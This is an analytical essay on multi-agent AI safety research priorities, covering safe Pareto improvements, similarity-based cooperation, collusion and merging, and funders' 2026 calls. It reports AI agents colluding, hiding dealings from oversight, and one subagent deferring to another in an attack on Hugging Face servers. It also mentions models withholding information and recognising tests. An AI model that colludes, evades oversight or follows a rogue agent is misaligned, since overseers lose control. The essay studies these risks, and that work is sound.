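ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents capable and aligned. It believes it can make progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. The centrepiece of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* will be an arena in the UK, due to open in early 2027. Agents there will run small businesses that sell real products, while rival teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The arena could provide some of the missing evidence on failures between agents with different owners.

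Work on these mechanisms and on present failures can also share funding. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, names ARIA's thesis as an inspiration for its call for research on risks from large groups of agents with different owners.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties may fail to agree on a contract because they disagree about what would happen without one. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules that leaves neither party worse off, however they would have played under the old rules.

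*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that fits a dispute between two companies. Companies A and B both want to dominate a market, and each has an agent that can stand firm or give way. If both stand firm, a price war costs each company 9. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 3 each. B's agent could also leave the market, which would give A 8 and B nothing, but the agent never will, because B always gets more by giving way.

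Suppose each company is confident that the other will give way. Each then expects 5 and will refuse anything less. But no outcome is worth more than 8 in total, so no single deal can satisfy both, and they may end up in a price war.

Instead, the companies can give their agents the same choice as before but attach new consequences to it. The table lists A's result first.

| The agents' choices | Old result | New result | What the companies do |
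|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: a price war with probability 5/12, otherwise both give way |
| A stands firm, B gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B leaves the market and A pays B 3 |
| A gives way, B stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B leaves the market and A pays B 5 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B leaves the market and A pays B 4 |

Every new result is half the old one plus 2.5, so each agent faces the same decision on a different scale. For example, an agent that thinks the other has a 1/6 chance of standing firm is indifferent between its two options under both sets of rules. If the agents choose as they would have under the old rules, neither company loses and at least one gains. The companies don't have to agree on what the agents would have chosen.

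The argument assumes that agents never pick an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and scale. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because Trhlik and colleagues found that the models' trade-offs can change with the task.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea. In its example, two countries claim the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. The governments tell the commissions not to send the army, and to treat conflicting claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same demands as they would have without these instructions, but if both insist on the desert, nobody fights.

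This version does give the negotiators new goals, and each side has to verify that the other's negotiator has them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using only promises that an outsider can check afterwards from what the parties did, as in the example of the two companies. A court could enforce such promises, and the parties could even play the new game themselves.

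In 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld ran experiments on randomly generated games, not AI agents. They found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods had. They also proved that if players can sell an outsider a stake in the result, much like an insurance contract, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff is not fixed.

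The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test when language models recommend hasty commitments that would rule out a safe improvement later, first in conversations and then in negotiations between agents. So far it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. It also explains why a party might refuse an improvement that benefits everyone. One side may suspect that the other will demand more once a breakdown does less harm, or each may insist on a different improvement, which recreates the original dispute.

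### Cooperation between similar agents

Two agents that run on the same model will often make the same decision. This gives them a possible reason to cooperate that people rarely have. Suppose both plan to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma described above, and one considers defecting. If it does, the other will defect too with probability *b* and otherwise cooperate. Defecting then earns an average of

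1 × *b* + 3 × (1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*

Cooperating earns 2, so it is the better choice if *b* is above 1/2. Causal decision theorists object to this reasoning, arguing that one agent's choice doesn't *cause* the other's, so each agent should still defect. Evidential decision theorists reply that a choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do, and that a sensible agent uses this evidence.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models react when they learn how similar the other player is to them. Six always defected at a similarity score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and cooperated every time once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell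 back to zero at higher scores.

The score's source had little effect on how most of the models responded. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls, which has no bearing on how anyone will play. Gemini and Claude still responded to these scores. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised them as noise but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

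The researchers then calculated real similarity scores by comparing how the models answered existing tests. With scores from a personality test or a set of moral dilemmas, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than with mediation in *CoopEval*. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they achieved less than 2%, because their answers differed so much. When the models themselves rated how similar they were, they tended to give high ratings, and they achieved 40% to 80% of the possible gain, depending on the test and on what they saw.

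Similarity can therefore lead present models to cooperate a lot, but often for bad reasons. A dishonest seller could show a buyer's agent an impressive but meaningless similarity score, then exploit the agent's trust.

### Backfire risk

In all these games, cooperation benefits the players, but the payoffs don't include the effects on anyone else. In the computing-cluster example, two companies did best by restraining themselves. The same payoffs could describe two shops that can form a cartel by keeping prices high instead of undercutting each other. A mechanism that secures the 3, 3 outcome is useful for the computing cluster, but it would also help the shops overcharge their customers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

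The skills behind cooperation have the same double use. An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat, understanding what others believe helps it deceive them, and being able to punish cheats lets it extort others. ARIA's list of what agents could do beyond human abilities includes hiding the true nature of their dealings from oversight. These risks make ARIA's plan to work on coordination separately from alignment look riskier, because misaligned agents could do more harm if they coordinate well.

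Some mechanisms could also exclude people. A person can't make an agreement with a language model if it requires each party to read the other's code or requires the two to be very similar. If agents can make reliable deals with one another more easily than with people, they will have less reason to deal with people.

Critch gave a similar warning in 2020, when he scored research areas by how much they would help humanity survive. He gave 2 out of 10 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train several agents in a shared environment. This research usually involves no humans, so he thought its main use would be to deploy fleets of agents that might endanger people. He thought research on cooperative agents could help but also carried risks. He also expected the area to need no extra attention by 2030, and scored its neglect for that year at 0 out of 10. Critch called his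 scores entirely subjective, and they predate today's language-model agents. But his concern about leaving humans out also applies to *CoopEval*, where all the players are AI models and no one outside the game can be harmed.

Training can also backfire. OpenAI blames training in delegation for the messages behind the attack on Hugging Face. Training subagents to defer to the agent in charge may also have played a part, since one agent gave up its objections on another's word. This is only a suspicion, but if it is right, the deference that makes a team efficient also makes its members more likely to follow a bad leader.

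The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a kind of safe Pareto improvement called *surrogate goals*, which draw threats away from what an agent's owner values. For instance, a developer could make an AI care intensely about a worthless object, so that an extortionist would threaten the object instead of people. The organisation worries that a rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when a war has made it impossible to reach anyone for approval. It suggests an exception for such cases and expects the added risk to be minimal. That seems optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether humans were out of reach, and in recent incidents agents have misjudged both what was real and what their overseers had authorised.

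Funders have begun to take backfire risk into account. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* invites proposals only for methods that work when each agent pursues its own interests. It identifies two approaches as potentially dual-use: having agents reward or punish one another, and having an agent deliberately influence how others learn. The foundation will not fund a project if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to a general tool such as a contract, whose effects depend on who signs it.

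Researchers can also use mechanisms to reduce collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two agents decided how much of several goods to produce. They ran the simulation 90 times under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs when the agents faced no restrictions, and a written ban in their instructions made no reliable difference. In the third condition, the researchers published rules with fixed penalties, and software checked the market's results for signs of coordination and applied the penalties. Under this system, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

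This is good evidence that agents respond more to enforcement than to instructions. But the experiment used simple markets with two firms, where the regulator could see all the relevant results and had defined collusion in advance. Real regulators would find both much harder. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can test a mechanism for cooperation and collusion at the same time. Tewolde proposes publishing the results on a "mechanism card", which would list the mechanism's requirements, guarantees, performance and known failures, much like the model cards that developers publish.

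### Whether merging carries the same risk

Merging would allow more complete collusion than any contract can. If two rival shops merge their pricing agents, the new agent maximises their joint profit and has no competitor to undercut. It needs no secret messages, which an investigator could intercept. Members of an ordinary cartel may cheat or confess, which is how many cartels end, but a merger of the kind Dai described leaves no separate agents to do either. A merger is also harder to reverse than a contract, which can expire.

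Merging is in one respect easier to detect than price fixing. Two agents can fix prices without communicating, but they can hardly transfer all their assets to a third agent unnoticed, and competition authorities already review mergers between companies. This protection would last only as long as the AIs obey their owners and the owners obey the law.

Theoretical work on merging is less likely to do harm in the near future than research on contracts. Someone could fix prices with a better tool for writing and enforcing contracts as soon as it appears, but a new theorem about merged utility functions would be of little use to a cartel now, because nobody can build the agent it describes. The work on merging is more dangerous if it succeeds, though theorists could reduce that danger by working out how to protect outsiders. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't help with this, because it requires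 the policy to be Pareto-optimal only for the principals, and a merged agent can meet that standard while giving no weight to anyone else.

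## Which work should come first?

Researchers who test contracts and reputation systems use the same AI models, and often the same simulated markets, as researchers who study failures among present agents, so the two groups can share staff and funding. Research on merged utility functions and collective idealisation requires different skills and experiments, so a funder or new researcher has to decide how to divide effort between that research and near-term multi-agent safety.

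### The argument for present failures

The argument for near-term multi-agent safety has four premises:

- AI agents already fail together.
- Researchers can measure these failures.
- Companies will not fix them without outside help.
- Solutions found now will carry over to more capable systems.

After the attack on Hugging Face, few people would deny that groups of agents can fail when one organisation runs them all. Failures between agents with different owners are mostly still to come. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for a 2026 funding call, acknowledges that most present cases involve teams of agents under a single principal, and that wider ecosystems are only beginning to appear. Research on those ecosystems therefore also prepares for the future, though a nearer future than one in which governments merge their AI systems. The damage so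 far has also been limited, so a critic can accept that the failures are real and still think a later war between AI systems would matter far more.

Measurement is an advantage because it lets researchers find out that a remedy doesn't work. For example, a written ban failed to stop simulated firms from colluding. But the failures that are easiest to measure may not be the ones that matter. Schmidt Sciences thinks a shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments is holding the field back. It won't fund work on simple repeated games unless applicants can show how the results extend to agents that use tools and remember past events. The four games in *CoopEval* probably wouldn't qualify for funding on their own.

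*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes another difficulty with testing. Some models now show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. Researchers could also measure things other than present failures, such as how well a model predicts people's considered views.

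The claim that companies need outside help fits some failures much better than others. A company whose own agents break into someone else's servers has good reasons to act, and OpenAI changed its training and monitoring after the attack. Casper and Mindermann also report that worries about reliability and security are a leading reason people don't adopt agents, so a developer who removes those worries can sell more. But when harm arises between agents with different owners, each company suffers only some of the harm and can't fix the whole problem alone. For example, Schmidt Sciences says new communication protocols for agents tend to be designed for usefulness ahead of security. Everyone wants to use the protocol that others already use, so an insecure one can become very hard to replace.

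The premises therefore support different answers. Most of the failures that have clearly happened were within a single organisation, which has the power and the motive to fix them. Companies are least likely to fix failures that arise between organisations, but the evidence for those failures comes mainly from simulations.

Even where companies neglect a problem, more research may not be needed. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had known for years how to prevent some prominent AI incidents of the past year, and that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. They are writing about AI incidents in general, including sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users. Where the same is true of multi-agent failures, regulation would help more than another study.

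The least certain premise is that solutions will carry over to stronger systems. An experiment by researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk shows that a remedy can fail even when only the game changes. They took training methods that had taught agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, and tried them in a second game. In this game, two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The researchers paired agents from separate training runs to imitate products of different developers. In the concert game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs often ended up with a result that was worse for both than another they could have reached.

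Rules imposed on agents from outside, such as enforced contracts and identity checks, depend less on how a particular model makes decisions, so they are more likely to last. But more capable agents will be better at finding loopholes, and nobody has yet tested the mechanisms in *CoopEval* against agents trained to exploit them. The four premises are a good argument for work on rules and infrastructure shared by agents with different owners, but a weaker one for work on every failure that has appeared so far.

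### What funders asked for in 2026

Funders have reached a similar view. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, called for research proposals and offered up to $10 million in total. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the work is needed because interactions among agents are becoming complex faster than existing safety models can handle. Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years. The full budget would fund ten projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000 each.

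Under the selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers ask whether "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences rules out solutions that rely on one principal controlling all the agents. A better monitor for OpenAI's own test runs would probably fail both tests, although the lack of one contributed to the largest incident so far.

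The call includes some new coordination mechanisms. It invites work on commitments that an agent makes by delegating to a sub-agent whose code others can check, which people cannot do. It also covers identity systems that still work after agents merge, and formal definitions of goals that belong to a group of agents but to none of its members. However, it excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work, toy systems, and tools whose main purpose is to help people cooperate. A theorem about the starting weights of a merged agent would be unlikely to qualify, as would most work on collective idealisation. Schmidt Sciences explains that other channels already support some of the excluded topics, so an exclusion does not mean the funders consider a topic worthless.

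The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists no awards in its posts up to 9 September 2026, so the terms of the call are the better evidence of the funders' priorities.

*Prioritisation*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes an earlier call in 2025 in which the foundation gave high priority to evaluating the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems that affect cooperation. The distinction matters for a model such as o3, which understood how to help a group but often withheld information. For work on AI that helps people cooperate, the unit also points students to other organisations, such as the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new models of governance.

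ARIA's separate programme has some room for theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build tools for secure coordination and describes a theory track that starts with two teams. The theorists study, among other things, models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. Principals who wanted to merge their AI systems would need something like these proofs to check the new agent before handing over their assets. The proofs would not help them decide how much weight each principal should have.

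Government-backed priorities are similar. Casper and Mindermann include "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and describe practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than most others. They also want researchers to design markets suited to AI participants, along with reputation, mediation and contracting systems for agents. They say their contributors do not all agree on how to rank these goals, so the statement shows that experts take the subject seriously, but not that they would put it first.

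Near-term multi-agent safety thus has dedicated funding and official recognition, while the $10 million call leaves little room for the theory of merging. Research on new mechanisms is therefore more neglected, which is a reason to put it first only if the work is worth doing.

### Critch's scores and Christiano's question

Critch tried to judge both neglect and value in 2020, when he scored ten research areas. The table shows five of them, with every score out of 10. The last two columns show helpfulness multiplied by neglect, which Critch did not calculate.

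| Research area | Helpfulness to human survival | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

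Agent foundations is the study of what it means to be an agent and make decisions, mostly through decision theory and game theory. The theory of merged utility functions draws on it and on computational social choice. Critch values agent foundations partly because society will repeat the same basic operations an enormous number of times. Suppose AI systems perform an operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. People would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each operation will succeed to be even 55% sure that they all will (0.9999994¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

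He gave the area only 3 for helpfulness because others could misuse the results. A very good theory of human decisions might help advertisers control public opinion, for example. He recommended applying the theory to fairness, accountability and social choice, and doubted the value of using it to speed up AI in general. He expected the area to stay neglected because about half the world's progress came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and universities showed little sign of joining in.

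Computational social choice scored much higher because Critch expected it to supply the principles by which algorithms would hold other algorithms accountable. He called leaving these questions to future AI "a terrible idea", because people who had not studied them would be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable. He forecast that the field would be only slightly less neglected by 2030, because he expected companies to make more decisions that affect all of society, which would make the field more popular but also more necessary.

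Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score of 2 because of how he expected companies to use the research. He believed that most of the existential risk from AI in the coming decades and centuries would come from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems. Near-term multi-agent safety studies that danger, so the score should not count against it. His forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would need no extra attention by 2030 doesn't apply to multi-agent safety either, since Google DeepMind says that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

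Accountability, or ways of holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do, has the highest product in both years. It would help with present failures, since someone has to trace harm through a chain of agents to an owner. The scores therefore favour social choice over training agents together, but not new mechanisms over everything that helps now.

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano questioned the high score for social choice. He preferred to improve existing institutions and asked which risks would remain that technical research could reduce. Critch answered that outsiders must be able to see that an AI is beneficial and fair. He thought such systems were necessary to bring the overall risk of existential catastrophe below about 1% to 3%. He assigned the largest share of his probability of such a catastrophe to causes other than individual AI systems having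 the wrong objectives.

Another commenter argued that it was too early to assume that AI calls for the same reforms as good government in general, because research on agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging pattern that one specific regulation could prevent. The commenter also asked why anyone would rely entirely on aligning each AI with its user when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano agreed that such an assumption would be premature, but asked why Critch considered the alternative so much more important before taking neglect into account. He said he would have ranked the areas differently, though he had not thought about it deeply.

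Evidence since then supports parts of both views. As Christiano would expect, the familiar institutions of contracts and published penalties have worked well in experiments with AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face fits Critch's prediction that events would move too fast for people to follow, since the agents exchanged messages for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing. But the remedy was automatic monitoring, and people didn't need a new theory of social choice to see that the agents should not have broken in. Such a theory would matter more when the principals disagree about what the agents should do.

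### Problems that are hard to see

Wei Dai thinks the most valuable problems to work on are those neglected because few people recognize them. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy the AI anyway.

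Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to deal with the illegible ones, so the work could have little value or even do harm. Researchers and funders are also likely to overlook illegible problems for the same reasons as everyone else. Dai concludes that effort is best spent making illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them. Once a problem is legible, people who care about existential risk should consider moving on to another.

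Critch had used similar reasoning when he gave preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, a score of only 1 out of 10. He and Christiano disagreed about the underlying model of deployment. Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, and safety research adds two points to reliability at the start.

| When the company deploys | Without the research | With the research |
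|---|---|---|
| Critch: when reliability reaches 5 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3, reliability 5 |
| Christiano: when reliability and speed add up to 10 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

In Critch's model, the research only brings deployment forward, while in Christiano's it also makes the deployed system more reliable. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can agree that a safety method works and still disagree about whether it helps.

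Readers of Dai's essay disputed the assumption that leaders wait for solutions. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suspected that some obscure problems are neglected for good reason, and asked which of them had to be solved before people built a corrigible AI. Dai also describes a counterargument from Christiano, that solving a visible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less visible one. For instance, researchers may need to learn how to align present models before they can align much stronger ones.

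Failures among present agents have become much more legible since the summer of 2026. Casper and Mindermann support one part of Dai's argument when they describe progress on the reliability and security of agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". But they also report that deployment of agents has risen sharply since 2025, while many of the problems remained unsolved. Legible problems may therefore slow deployment, but they don't stop it, and fixing them should make at least some of that deployment safer.

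Dai's argument supports new coordination mechanisms less than it first appears to. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai lists the risk that AIs will coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated. The hidden problem is the danger of mergers, which researchers can explain without designing a better way to merge. Dai also considers the ability of AI to do philosophy "largely still illegible and hence neglected". This favours work on how well models reason about fairness and ethics, which collective idealisation would need but which is useful even without it.

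### A rough calculation

A simple model can show where the disagreement lies. The numbers in it are purely illustrative. Let the value of a project be

value = harm × chance that the harm arises × chance that the work helps × chance that nobody else does it in time

Suppose the harm from having no good new mechanisms would be 10 units and the harm from failures like those seen now would be 2. The smaller harm is much more likely to arise, and a project has twice the chance of preventing it. A project on new mechanisms has a low chance of preventing harm because future researchers or AI systems may still do the work before anyone needs it. The chance is higher for present failures because people need those solutions soon.

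The values are then

- new mechanisms: 10 × 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0006
- present failures: 2 × 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.00144

In this estimate, research on present failures is 2.4 times as valuable as research on new coordination mechanisms. The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the rest unchanged, to reverse the ranking.

| Factor | New mechanisms | Order reverses above | Present failures | Order reverses below |
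|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | 24 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Chance that the harm arises | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Chance that the work helps | 0.001 | 0.0024 | 0.002 | 0.00083 |
| Chance that nobody else does it in time | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

The model can't prove that present failures should come first, because nobody knows, to within a factor of 2.4, how likely a theory project is to help. It is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who expects AI to take over the research soon will put the last factor for new mechanisms well below 0.48, while someone who expects powerful AI systems to make lasting agreements before then will put it higher.

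The model also leaves out side effects. If Dai is right, fixing present failures might speed up deployment and make some hidden problem more likely to cause a disaster. Suppose such a disaster would do 10 units of harm. An added chance of only about 1 in 7,000 would cancel the whole benefit of 0.00144. New mechanisms could also backfire, so a fair comparison has to include this risk for both kinds of research.

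Even if the numbers were right, they would not mean that everyone should work on present failures. The first few researchers in a field usually find the easiest improvements. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so an extra researcher is worth less as a field grows. The best split then gives each field a share in proportion to its value:

share for new mechanisms = 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.00144) ≈ 29%

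The other 71% goes to present failures, so 29 of every 100 researchers would work on new mechanisms. If only 5 worked on new mechanisms and 95 on present failures, the next researcher would add about eight times as much by joining the 5 (0.0006/5 against 0.00144/95). A newcomer can therefore have good reason to join the field that deserves less effort overall. This advantage would be smaller if the estimate of 0.2 already accounted for how few people work on new mechanisms, because the calculation would then count the same neglect twice.

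### How timing changes the answer

The timing of research affects the chance that nobody else will do it in time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, wrote in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that people are nearsighted about time and struggle to see distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years on such a problem may find that another one mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

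He gave four reasons why other work can be *more* valuable when people do it early:

- **Course setting.** Changing direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way.
- **Self-improvement.** Training and better organisation pay off for longer.
- **Growth.** An early hour spent recruiting people can lead to many more hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some tasks have stages that people must complete in order, as builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

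Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also allowed for some specific research early on, if it shows whether a risk is credible or gives a subject enough academic standing to attract more people.

Research on present failures mostly avoids the problem of nearsightedness, since researchers can examine the agents involved. The problem has also become smaller for research on new mechanisms since 2014. Ord cited a survey of experts that year whose median estimate was an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 25 years away. AI models now prove conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so the wait is probably shorter, and researchers have a better idea of what kind of system they are planning for. But the same progress makes it more likely that an AI will soon do the theoretical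 work in a few hours.

A reader of Ord's essay suggested that starting early also helps because one person can do a larger share of a field's work before the field grows. Another reader replied that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. This reply is a useful check on arguments for working on a problem because it is neglected. An early theorem about merging adds little if a later researcher would have proved it easily. It adds more if it persuades others to join the field, but few machine learning researchers have extended Critch and Russell's result, which suggests that theorems alone have not done this.

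The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons to think that waiting for more capable AI could fail:

- Alignment may go wrong at an early stage, so that people never have a trustworthy AI to ask.
- Developers may move quickly to very capable systems without first building weaker ones that can help.
- Even well-aligned early systems will have to bargain over what kind of successors to build, and a poor bargaining method could become permanent.
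- Competition may leave too little time to solve the problem when it arises.

Each of these makes it more likely that nobody else will do the work in time. They apply best to research on avoiding disastrous conflict, which the Center on Long-Term Risk mainly wants to prevent. The Center argues that this work is tractable because preventing the worst conflicts should be easier than also securing every benefit of cooperation.

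The last factor also varies between tasks in the same field. It is probably far below 0.48 for a precisely stated theorem about merged agents, because an AI may prove it soon after someone asks. It is higher for tasks that depend on people and take time whatever AI can do, such as getting governments to agree on what a fair merger would require. A study of how people's views change over a year of reflection takes at least a year, and its results would be useful to any AI that later tried to extrapolate those views. Such work also helps to set the direction of research, because it can show early whether collective idealisation deserves a larger effort. Ord thought it quite plausible that direction-setting work is worth ten times as much when done early. If that were true of a project on new mechanisms, its value in the rough calculation would rise from 0.0006 to 0.006, about four times the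 figure for an ordinary project on present failures.
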